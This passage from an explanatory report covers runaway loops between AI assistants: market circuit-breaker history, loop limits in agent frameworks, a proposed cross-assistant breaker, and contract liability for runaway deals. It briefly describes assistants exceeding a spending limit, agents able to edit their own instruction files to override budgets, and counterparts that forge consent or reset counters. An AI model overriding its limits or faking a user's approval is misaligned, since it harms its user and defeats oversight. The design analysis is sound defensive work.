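A band prevents absurd trades without stopping sensible ones, which is its advantage over a halt. With a 5% band around an average price of $40, trades can take place only between $38 and $42, so a stub quote at a penny is harmless.

But the band moves with the price. A stock that rose 1% every five minutes would stay well inside a 5% band and still more than double in a trading day of six and a half hours. The market-wide halt doesn't have this weakness, because it measures every fall from the previous day's close. Likewise, in the concert ticket bidding, a rule against raising a bid by more than 15% at a time would never stop two assistants that raise it by 10%.

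### Knight Capital had limits that stopped nothing

A broker passes customers' orders to the exchanges. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block faulty or excessive orders. Knight Capital, whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in US-listed stocks, did not have adequate ones. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what followed. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

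Knight's routing program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old version used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using that version in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter without retesting the old code. When Knight installed new software in July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers. On August 1, a new kind of order activated the old code on that server, and it kept sending orders after customers' orders were filled because the counter no longer stopped it.

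Knight sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing just 212 small customer orders. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. The program would have kept sending orders however the market reacted, so this was not a feedback loop between two parties. But like the file monitors that Ash left running in the laboratory, the program failed because it had lost its stopping rule.

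Knight did have several limits and warnings:

- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Staff had to notice the problem on a screen that didn't display the limit.
- A cap on prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the fault before trading began. Nobody acted on them, because they were not designed as alerts.

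The staff's first attempts to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

A basic check comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would have caught the fault within seconds, without any information about the old code. Knight had missed an earlier chance to add such a check. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the real market. According to the SEC, the company fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly how to stop erroneous orders.

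### A thousand halts in one morning

Price bands performed worst on August 24, 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after Chinese stocks fell. The trouble was mostly in exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of assets, often stocks, and their shares trade like a company's. A fund's share price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

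Traders can't do this while the fund is halted, and they can't do it safely if many stocks in the basket are halted or haven't opened. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 fund halts that morning, about 85% of all halts that day. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes 1,278 halts to 327 funds and similar products, though the 85% figure suggests this total includes ordinary stocks.

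A band can also prolong a pricing error by slowing the price's return to normal. Say a fund with a 10% band is worth $40 but opens at $28 by mistake. If each reopening takes place at the edge of the previous band, the price hits a limit at $30.80, $33.88 and $37.27 before it can reach $40. With five-minute pauses, correcting the error takes at least 15 minutes.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds. Only 90 had any halts, but 50 of those had more than four, and one had 11. (The cover memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number without halts.) The most telling case is an iShares fund that follows the S&P 500. Between its two halts, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for two other funds that follow the same index.

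The three funds held nearly the same stocks, so a fall in those stocks can't explain the difference. The halts may have driven traders away from the iShares fund, but the fund may also have hit its price bands because trading in it had already broken down. Cornerstone Research, the consultancy that did the analysis, called it exploratory and did not try to separate the two explanations.

### The magnet effect

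China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first day and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening.

Many people blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to act before a halt and so bring it about. China's thresholds encouraged this because, after the first halt, anybody who needed to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute pause.

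Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), showed that the effect doesn't require panic. Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about a stock than the other. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 worth of stock. While the market is open, the optimist can manage the risk by selling a little whenever the price falls. If the market closes for the day and the price halves before it reopens, the optimist loses the entire original $100.

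Optimists therefore have to repay their loans before trading stops. To do that, they must sell stock to the pessimists, who will hold more of it only at a lower price. Investors foresee this, so the price falls in advance, and near the threshold each piece of bad news lowers it more than it would without a breaker. The breaker thus makes the price more likely to reach the threshold, even though every investor in the model behaves rationally.

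China's experience fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The currency was falling that week, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire. On January 11, with the breaker gone, the same index fell about 5% anyway.

Studies of individual stocks disagree about whether prices speed up as they approach a limit. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that they did in Taiwan near the upper daily limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect in Spain. The rules may explain the difference, because investors have less reason to rush if they will be locked in for only a few minutes. In Taiwan, nobody could trade beyond the limit for the rest of the day. In Spain, reaching a limit led to a short auction, after which trading continued.

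Short pauses also have drawbacks. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Their results support using pauses to prevent bad trades, but not the popular idea that a pause calms the market.

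### From the exchange to two assistants

Knight's lesson applies most directly to assistants. Marta can put a limit in the software that sends her assistant's messages and payments, to be checked after the language model decides what to send. Like a price ceiling, this limit doesn't need Joel's cooperation. But it has to block the message or payment, because a warning might go unread, as Knight's 97 emails did.

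A pause is less promising, since it helps only if something changes before the exchange resumes. In 2010, new buyers could arrive within five seconds. If Marta's and Joel's assistants stop thanking each other for five minutes and then resume with the same thread and instructions, the next message will probably be another thank-you. During the pause, a person has to look at the thread or the software has to change what the assistants may do next. Designers therefore have to decide separately what limits to set and on what terms the exchange can resume.

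The magnet effect could appear where an assistant gains by acting before the limit. If both assistants know that the ticket bidding will pause at $150 and that the highest bidder at that moment gets the ticket, each has a reason to jump straight to $150. Neither assistant gains such an advantage in the thank-you exchange, so a known limit should do no harm there. These are inferences from market studies, none of which tested language models.

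The biggest difference is that an exchange has an operator. CME could see every E-Mini order and stop all the traders at once. Two assistants have no operator in common unless both run on the same platform, and even then they might continue by email, much as stocks kept trading elsewhere when the New York Stock Exchange slowed down. Either assistant can still end the loop by not replying, but that doesn't undo a purchase or a booking. The exchanges could cancel thousands of trades in May 2010 because their members had accepted rules that allowed it, but Marta and Joel haven't agreed to any such rules.

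## How should a circuit breaker between assistants work?

Marta and Joel have no operator in common, so each needs a breaker that works from one end of the exchange. Agent frameworks already contain most of the parts, but their limits usually cover only what an agent does in response to one message, and a runaway loop consists of many messages.

### Limits that restart with every message

A framework calls the model, runs any tools specified in the model's output and calls the model again with the results. This cycle could continue forever, so frameworks cap it. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, the default cap is 25 steps per run. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's Python toolkit, describes a similar cap on turns. Exceeding either cap raises an error.

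Caps don't always count what a developer expects. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a LangGraph user, nirgi, described a run that produced 77 messages under a limit of 50. A forum reply said that the limit counts the scheduler's steps, and that running several tools at once counts as only one step.

Neither cap would stop the lunch thread. Every email starts a new run, in which the model reads the thread and writes a reply, so each run uses about one of its 25 steps. After 1,000 emails, the assistants have completed 1,000 short runs, none of them near the limit, and even lowering the cap to one step would make no difference.

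AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft, has the same weakness with a wider choice of limits. A developer can stop a group of agents after a number of messages, tokens or seconds, or when a certain word appears. According to Microsoft's *Termination*, these conditions reset automatically after each run. In the guide's own example, a writer and a critic work on a haiku with a limit of three messages, including the request. The first run ends after the critic's comments. In the second, the writer revises the poem, the critic approves it, and the writer spends the last message thanking the critic for the kind words and offering further help. A person started that second run. If an incoming email had started it, the courtesies could have continued a few messages at a time. (AutoGen's developers now send new projects to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, according to AutoGen's project page.)

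A limit can also be in the wrong place within a single program. Hou and colleagues give the example of Bisheng, an agent project whose code keeps calling the model for as long as the model requests another web search. The code's command for leaving a loop exits only the inner loop that handles tools, and the outer loop continues.

Reaching a turn limit can produce a new message. OpenAI's guide shows how to replace the error with a reply: "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." A person might try that once or twice, but an assistant instructed to answer every message would do it immediately, and its new request would restart the turn count.

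Limits work better when one program can see the whole exchange. If one OpenClaw agent messages another in the same installation, the two can alternate for five turns by default and 20 at most, according to OpenClaw's *Session tools*. In group discussions, OpenClaw stops the agents after four rounds or 32 turns, or as soon as all of them pass. Marta's and Joel's assistants don't share an installation, so neither limit applies to them.

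Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes limits at the receiving end, which is closer to what Marta needs. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and a user can run several sessions that message each other. The receiving session limits the rate of repeated messages from each sender, discards identical repeats that arrive within a short time and queues at most 50 messages. Anthropic concludes that a loop between two sessions stops on its own. That is plausible if each session writes only in reply to the other, because a discarded message can't trigger a reply. But two assistants that thank each other in new words at a modest pace might never reach these limits. The limits might also discard a message that matters, such as the one saying that the noodle bar is closed.

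| Limit | What it counts | When the count restarts |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps | Every run |
| OpenAI's toolkit | Turns | Every run |
| AutoGen | Messages, tokens, time and others | Every run |
| OpenClaw, one agent to another | Turns by both agents | Every new request |
| OpenClaw, group discussion | Rounds and turns | Every message from outside |
| OpenClaw, pairs of bots | Messages in the last 60 seconds | Continuously |

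### Finished tasks

Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents that may have different owners, gives each unit of work, called a task, a state that shows whether it has finished. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists completed, failed and canceled as terminal states, while a task that needs more input from the user is only interrupted. According to *Life of a Task*, a page of the protocol's documentation, rejected is also a terminal state, and a task in a terminal state cannot restart. The Agentic AI Foundation says version 1.0 added the rejected state, which lets an agent decline explicitly.

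If the lunch were such a task, it would be complete at the fourth message, and neither assistant could add a thank-you to it, but either could open a new task. A follow-up gets a new task but keeps the same context identifier, so a limit per task would reset and a limit per context would not. Agents can also exchange messages outside any task. *Life of a Task* describes agents that negotiate the scope of a task in messages and create the task afterwards, so two assistants could negotiate indefinitely without ever creating a task.

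The Agentic AI Foundation explains that under the protocol, an agent can see the other agent's public description and the states of the task, but not its tools, memory or plans. Marta's assistant therefore can't check whether Joel's has a limit. The foundation lists a task's contents as identifiers, a state, a history and results, with no hop count.

Other standards work may supply some of the missing parts. In 2026, Chuang and Gustafsson proposed email headers that would mark a message as coming from an agent. Shapira and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative on agents in February 2026 whose priorities include identity, authorization and security. Reliable identities would help because a breaker must recognize Joel's assistant to keep a budget for it.

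### How an assistant stays silent

An assistant also needs a way to leave a message unanswered. In OpenClaw, the model writes a fixed code and the software discards it. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Messages*, if the model adds a full stop to the code or puts it in quotation marks, the software sends it as ordinary text, which the other assistant may then answer. The prompts for direct messages, including threads between two assistants, leave out the guidance on staying silent, though the code still works there.

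An empty reply can't replace a circuit breaker. If OpenClaw requires an answer and can't get one from the model, it may send the notice "No answer was returned. Ask again if you still need one." If the message came from Joel's assistant under Joel's name, this notice would probably start another round of messages.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, turns off its unprompted replies across a whole channel when the messages there stop giving it questions to answer or tasks to do, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*. Mentioning it by name turns them back on. In a thread it has already joined, though, it normally keeps replying until somebody tells it to respond only when mentioned.

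### Closed, open and half-open

Programmers have long used a circuit breaker with three states to protect programs from failed services. The states take their names from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit.

Suppose Marta's assistant uses a restaurant's booking service through a circuit breaker. While the breaker is closed, it lets requests through and counts failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it opens and refuses further requests without contacting the restaurant. A minute later it becomes half-open and lets one request through as a test. If that request succeeds, the breaker closes again; otherwise it opens for another minute.

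If a service fails while 600 assistants are using it and each waits exactly one minute before trying again, all 600 may retry at the same moment and overload it. If each instead waits a random time of up to a minute, the service gets about ten requests a second. Each further failure doubles the maximum wait, so the load on the service falls the longer the fault lasts.

An ordinary circuit breaker opens after failures, but nothing fails when two assistants keep thanking each other, because every email arrives and every reply goes out. A breaker between assistants has to count something else, such as the messages an assistant has sent since a person last took part.

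Growing delays alone would nearly end a loop. If an assistant waits one minute before its next reply and doubles the wait each time, it sends only 19 more messages in a year. But a message that needed an answer would have to wait just as long.

### A proposal: five fields on every message

The design proposed below uses mostly familiar parts, but the combination is untested. Its numbers are examples that developers should adjust once they know how long ordinary exchanges between assistants last.

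The software that sends a message attaches five fields to it. The table shows them for the fourth message of the lunch thread, in which Joel's assistant confirms the noodle bar.

| Field | Value | What the receiving software does |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written label | Written by software for Joel | Treats the message as automatic |
| Conversation identifier | A long random number | Charges any reply to the right budget |
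| Hop count | 4 | Adds one to any message that results |
| Expiry time | Friday, 1 p.m. | Discards the message after that time |
| Type | Final, do not answer | Updates the calendar and sends no reply |

The software should write these fields because a model might omit them or make them up. OpenClaw's software already marks messages between its own agents so that the receiving model doesn't treat them as instructions from the user. The label also has to differ from the 2004 "auto-replied" label, which means that the recipient's program should not answer at all.

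The "final" type would end the lunch thread at its fourth message, much as IRC's NOTICE prevents automatic replies. If the noodle bar turns out to be closed on Fridays, Marta's assistant can still send a new request, but the hop count and budgets don't reset.

The hop count follows the chain of causes rather than the conversation. If Marta's assistant reacts to the fourth message by writing to the restaurant, the new message has a hop count of five even though it starts a new thread. Otherwise, a new thread would reset the count, as a new task does in Agent2Agent. The web app builder Bubble similarly stops a chain of workflows that start one another when the chain exceeds a depth the app's developer has set, according to its *Infinite recursion protection*. A depth limit doesn't catch branching, because 1,000 jobs started by the same workflow all have a depth of one.

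The expiry time keeps an assistant from answering old messages after its machine has been off for a week. A day seems reasonable for most messages, but an invitation can expire when the event starts. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a message waiting for the user's approval normally expires after five minutes.

### Two budgets and a staged response

Each assistant also has two limits on automatic messages. It may send 20 in one conversation, and 40 to one counterpart across all conversations, before its own user has to take part again. Only the user can reset these counts. They don't reset over time, so a slow loop also reaches the limit. Changing the subject line or restarting the software doesn't reset them either.

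Twenty messages should be enough for most errands. The lunch took two from each assistant, and in Pan and colleagues' negotiations, the agents that consulted a user made five offers on average. The budget of 40 would cover 20 such lunches with Joel. OpenClaw has a similar rule on Telegram, where one limit covers a pair of bots across all topics in a chat, so they can't reset it by changing the topic.

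The breaker becomes stricter in stages:

| Stage | When it starts | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | First message | Reply at once |
| Slow | 11th message | Reply after a random wait of up to 1 minute, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 |
| Pause | After the 15th message, or three rounds without progress | Send nothing for 30 to 60 minutes |
| Trial | After the pause | Send one message, then continue up to the 20th if the reply shows progress |
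| User decides | After a failed trial, a used-up budget, a hop count of 40 or an offer beyond the price limit | Send nothing until the user answers |

Slowing down does little harm, since the five waits add at most 31 minutes. It also lets the assistant answer several waiting messages with one reply, which lowers the reply ratio in a group. These budgets would limit the five assistants in the group lunch thread to 100 messages in total, whereas they would otherwise send 1,024 in the fifth round of replies alone.

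When an assistant pauses, its open offers lapse, and the software sends one final message to tell the other side. Letting the offers lapse removes the incentive, seen in the concert ticket bidding, to jump ahead just before a pause. The other side's offers stay open until they expire, so nobody can escape an unwelcome offer by provoking a pause.

Progress has to be measurable. A round makes progress if it settles an open issue or shrinks the gap between the offers by at least 20%. One round without progress is not a concern, but three in a row suggest that the assistants are stuck.

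The price limit is separate from the stages, because a few messages can do a lot of damage. The software blocks any offer beyond the user's walk-away price. If the user hasn't set one, a buyer's or seller's price must stay between half and twice the last price a person approved. This reference price doesn't move with the bidding, unlike those used for price bands on stock exchanges.

The circuit breaker belongs in the software that sends messages and payments. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so they could override a budget stored in those files.

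### Four test cases

The design can be tried on paper against two historical loops, a laboratory exchange and the invented bicycle sale.

| Case | Rule that trips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Two vacation replies | "Final" type, or the old once-a-week rule | After one notice from each program at the latest |
| Fly book prices | Price limit | Third price change after a person sets the price |
| Nine-day relay | Conversation budget | After one agent's 15th message |
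| Bargaining with no possible deal | No progress | Seventh round |

If both vacation programs follow the design, Marta's notice is final and Joel's program doesn't answer it. If only Marta's program follows it, Joel's replies with its own notice, and hers doesn't reply because it has already sent him one that week. The new design therefore has to keep Moore's old rule for fixed notices. Without it, Marta's program could send 15 identical notices before it paused.

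In the book case, suppose a person at bordeebook had approved the price of $134.97 on April 19. Under the old rules, the third change would have raised it to about $275. That is over the limit of $269.94, so the software would have blocked the change and asked the seller. If profnath had used the same rule, starting from $106.23, the software would have stopped its third change too. The message budget alone would have paused bordeebook only after 15 changes, at about $4,800.

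The rule is harder to test on the relay because the study's two versions give different durations, nine days and an hour, but it would have worked in either case. In the one-hour version, if each agent took 30 seconds per turn and only one had a breaker, that agent would have paused after about half an hour, half of it spent waiting for the other's replies. In the nine-day version, if each message had 200 tokens and the reported 60,000 tokens were all written text, the agents exchanged 300 messages. That is about 17 a day from each agent, so the pause would have come on the first day. That pace would never have tripped OpenClaw's limit of 20 messages a minute. A test for progress would also have been unreliable, since every message raised a new question.

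In the bicycle sale with limits of $85 and $80, the gap shrinks by 18% in the fifth round, 11% in the sixth and 6% in the seventh. Both assistants then pause, after eight offers each, with their offers $5.35 apart. Each can use its trial message to offer its user's actual limit. This reveals the limit, but it finds a deal if one exists. No deal exists here, so the software asks the users, which is useful because only Marta can decide that the bicycle is worth $85 after all.

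Some of the failures described earlier would get past the breaker. It can't detect a high but stable price that stays below the limit. It would cut short a drifting conversation, but the assistants could still order Joel a vegetarian menu within 20 messages. It also wouldn't detect background programs like Ash's file monitors, which sent no messages.

### A counterpart that ignores or abuses the rules

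If Joel's assistant ignored every field and answered messages marked final, Marta's software would still count its own replies, using the email thread or Joel's address in place of the conversation identifier. The exchange would end after at most 41 messages. If Joel's assistant kept writing after that, Marta's software would store the messages without calling the model, so they would use none of her tokens.

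Joel's software could also reset the hop count to zero or falsely mark its messages as written by a person. Marta's breaker should therefore let incoming fields make its limits stricter but never looser. The drawback is that even when Joel writes the messages himself, Marta's assistant would have to ask her before sending him more than 20 replies.

Somebody might also trip a breaker on purpose. A rival for the noodle bar's last table could forge Joel's address and try to use up his budget. The budgets count only what Marta's assistant sends, so the rival would have to get it to reply. A stranger who hasn't seen the thread also can't guess the conversation identifier, and replies to messages without a valid identifier could draw on a small separate allowance of, say, three. If Marta's assistant had never exchanged messages with Joel's, its replies to Joel's would also draw on that allowance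 until Marta added Joel to her contacts.

The allowance also matters if an attacker invents 1,000 addresses. With the full budget for each address, Marta's assistant could send 20,000 messages and ask her 1,000 questions. An allowance of three replies each and no questions would limit it to 3,000 messages. An overall daily cap would reduce this further, but part of it should be reserved for known contacts. Otherwise the attacker could use up the cap and prevent the assistant from messaging anyone else.

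A bargaining partner could stall to make Marta's offers lapse. It would gain little, since it could have refused them instead, but the delay could hurt her if she needs the bicycle by Monday.

If both assistants pause at the same time, they could resume together and send messages that cross. The random length of the pause makes this unlikely. If each assistant resumes at a random moment within the same half hour and messages take five seconds to arrive, their messages cross about once in 180 attempts. If this happens, the software can treat both trials as failed and ask the users what to do.

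### Good deals cut short, and users who always say yes

The circuit breaker would disrupt the 200-message lease negotiation most. Each assistant sends 100 messages, so with a budget of 20, Marta would have to approve an extension four times and sit through several pauses. She would do better to set a budget of 120 at the start and scale the stages to match. Pauses are also a problem when buying a resold concert ticket, which may be gone after half an hour. For urgent errands, the software could skip the pause and ask her immediately.

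A stopped conversation must also remain reachable, unlike the retired agents in Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic, so new messages during a pause should go to the user without waking the model.

Asking the user helps only if the user thinks about the answer. If loops are rare, most of the questions will concern ordinary conversations, as most of a detector's alarms would, so Marta will soon learn that "yes" is nearly always right.

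The design should therefore limit what a careless "yes" can do. A "yes" allows 20 more messages but doesn't raise the price limit. To raise that, Marta has to type in a new amount. If she ignores the question, the conversation stays stopped. A loop can then run only as fast as she approves it, so even if she says yes five times a day, her assistant sends no more than 100 messages.

The question should show the number of messages, the current offers and the last few lines of the thread, all taken directly from the log because the agent's own summary is less reliable, as Pan and colleagues found. Waiting for the answer must not restart the count. OpenAI's shorter guide, also called *Running agents*, advises developers to treat approvals as paused runs, not new turns, partly to keep turn counts consistent.

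The answer also has to come from Marta. In Claude Code, a message from another session never counts as the user's consent, even though all the sessions belong to the same person. This rule matters more between assistants with different owners. If Joel's assistant writes that Marta has already agreed to continue, her software should ignore the claim.

### What one side can do alone

Marta can use most of these protections whatever Joel's assistant does.

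| Protection | Does it work if only Marta's side adopts it? |
|---|---|
| Message budgets, waits and pauses | Yes |
| Price limit | Yes |
| Test for progress | Yes, if her software can read the offers |
| Conversation identifier | Partly, since a thread or an address can replace it |
| Expiry of her offers | Partly, since Joel's assistant may still try to accept them |
| "Final" type and machine-written label | Only if Joel's software respects them |
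| Hop count | Only if the other assistants pass it on |

A shared standard would mainly help by ending loops sooner. If both assistants respect the "final" message type, the lunch thread stops after four messages. If only Marta has a breaker, her assistant pauses after its 15th message and uses its 16th as a trial. Joel's assistant replies with another courtesy, so the trial fails and the thread ends after 32 messages.

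## Is a user bound by what a runaway assistant agrees?

A circuit breaker can stop an assistant from making more offers, but it can't take back an offer that a seller has already accepted. The user is probably bound by that deal, even if no human read the exchange. The main exception is when the other side knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong. Judges disagree about how to apply that exception when both sides are programs.

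### Contracts between programs

In nearly every US state, an assistant can bind its user to a contract under a law drafted long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which appears in the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* also leaves the terms of the contract to the ordinary law that applies to it. Marta therefore can't escape a purchase just because she never saw it, but she keeps any other defense that contract law gives her.

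Under the act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed rules, such as a carmaker's computer ordering parts. They also foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The act also covers private sales, so it would apply to a resold concert ticket, though not to a lunch date.

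Section 10 can let a person cancel a purchase after a typing error, but not after their assistant overspends. Suppose Marta buys a ticket from a seller's program and types $1,500 instead of $150. If the program gave her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel, provided she reports it promptly, returns the ticket and hasn't benefited from it. The seller's terms can't take this right away. If Marta's assistant makes the same bid, she has no such right, because the rule covers only errors that an individual makes in dealing with somebody else's program.

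Another part of section 10 could matter more for assistants. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel a deal that the procedure would have caught if both had followed it. An agreed check on unusual prices might qualify, which would give legal force to a shared standard for assistants. However, the section concerns errors in transmission, and a runaway bid arrives exactly as the assistant sent it, so a court might reject the argument. Where section 10 provides no answer, the general law of mistake applies.

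### 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied that law to programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of the offers on it. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made those offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out.

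Two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange used the offers still available to judge whether they could repay, and by April 19 those offers were few and expensive. It concluded they might not be able to, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price it could find.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on other people's orders. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market value. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

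Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that users had not received enough notice for this to become part of the contract. Quoine therefore needed to show that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

Four of the five judges rejected this defense. They held that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Both programs had done what their programmers intended. The borrowers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but under the traditional common-law rule, the defense requires a mistake about a term of the contract, not just about the circumstances of the deal.

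The majority then considered what would follow if the mistake had been of the right kind. The common-law rule applies only if B2C2 actually knew of the mistake. A more flexible rule, from the branch of law called equity, can apply if B2C2 merely should have known, but it also requires unconscionable conduct. Since a program that always gives the same output for the same input has no knowledge of its own, the judges looked at its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to take advantage of this. They also counted anything he learned after writing the program, up to the moment of the trades, so that nobody could notice a fault and quietly leave the program running to profit from it.

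On the evidence, the answer was no. Boonen had first tried a much higher fallback price, then 50 bitcoin, then 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He thought it unlikely that anybody would ever trade at that price, and he didn't know about the fault at Quoine. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. (The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much, leaving the amount of damages for later.)

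The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", would have let the reversal stand. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and took Boonen's own reaction as the best evidence. Early the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority set this email aside because he wrote it after the trades, and thought it did not sound as if he had set a trap. Mance thought it showed that anybody who looked at the trades would have recognized an error at once.

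Under the majority's approach, a trader is safer the less attention anybody pays to the program. Mance's approach avoids this odd result, but it creates uncertainty because a seller can't rely on a deal until a human has looked at it. Mance tried to limit this uncertainty by allowing a reversal only if it did not harm innocent third parties. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges, but nobody argued that this should prevent a reversal.

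Neither opinion fits a language model well. The majority's test depends on a programmer who chose the price, or at least the rule that produced it. If an assistant offers $2,350 for a ticket, the nearest equivalent to that programmer might be the company that trained the model, the company that built the assistant, or the user who wrote the instruction. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

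### Unexpected outputs in the UN's model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025), explicitly covers programs whose output is unpredictable. The UN General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth has its own model law to help members adopt this and other recent UN texts (Slaw, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*).

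Under Article 5, a contract can't be invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a program's actions to whoever uses it to take those actions, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. An unexpected result alone doesn't change who the actions are attributed to. The guide stresses that attribution is separate from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind an output, and other law determines the consequences.

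Article 8 adds an exception, which countries may leave out. The other party can't rely on a program's action if two conditions hold:

- The program's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

This is more generous than the majority's test in the Quoine case, because the mistake doesn't have to concern a term of the contract and the other party needn't have tried to exploit it. But if the other party was asleep while its program accepted the offer, a court would still have to decide what that party should have known. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on the state of mind behind a program's actions but left the question to judges. The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, so a ticket site could make all bids final.

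### A ticket for $2,350

Suppose Marta told her assistant to beat every rival bid for a concert ticket by 10%, but never to bid more than $150. After a long exchange with Joel's assistant, hers lost track of the limit. It won the ticket for about $2,350, and the seller wants Marta to pay.

| Rule | What Marta would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10 of the US act | The seller ignored an agreed procedure that would have caught the error | Little help without such an agreement |
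| Majority in the Quoine case | A mistake about a term that the seller knew of, or should have known of and exploited | Probably bound |
| Mance's dissent | Any reasonable trader would have recognized a fundamental error | Uncertain |
| Article 8, where enacted | She couldn't have expected the bid, and the seller should have known that | Uncertain |

The price is more than Marta wanted to pay, but it isn't high enough to support her defense, because some fans do pay thousands of dollars for a concert and the seller could plausibly have thought the bid was genuine. If the assistant had instead bought the fruit fly book for $23.7 million, hardly any seller could claim to have taken the order seriously. The seller's position would also be weaker if identical seats were on sale for $80, or if the seller had watched two programs outbid each other every 30 seconds and waited for the price to rise.

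Marta's own instruction also counts against her, because telling the assistant to beat every bid by 10% makes escalation foreseeable. Her only protection was a limit that the model could fail to retain. As such failures become better known, it will be harder for users to call them unexpected and for sellers to say they had no reason for suspicion.

Comparing the assistant to a human employee instead of a tool wouldn't necessarily help Marta. If an employee appears to have authority to buy, a secret spending limit generally doesn't release the employer from the deal. The employer can try to recover the money from the employee, but an assistant has no money, so Marta would have to pursue the company behind it. The UN model law doesn't affect such claims, which would depend on the product's terms and on consumer law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026)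 described the question of responsibility as wide open in June.

Her bank may not help either. In November, major US banks were changing their terms to make customers fully liable for wrong transfers by AI assistants, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Barmann's *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (2026) reported in October that some were banning such assistants from accounts altogether. US rules limit a customer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account. It is unclear whether this applies to a program that exceeds its instructions. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such disputes to test the limits of consumer protection law. California is examining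 whether the banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Marta would also have to prove what her limit was. A bank may see what an assistant spent but not what its user authorized. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google's payment protocol for agents records the information each participant received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Such records can help establish what happened, but they don't determine who pays.

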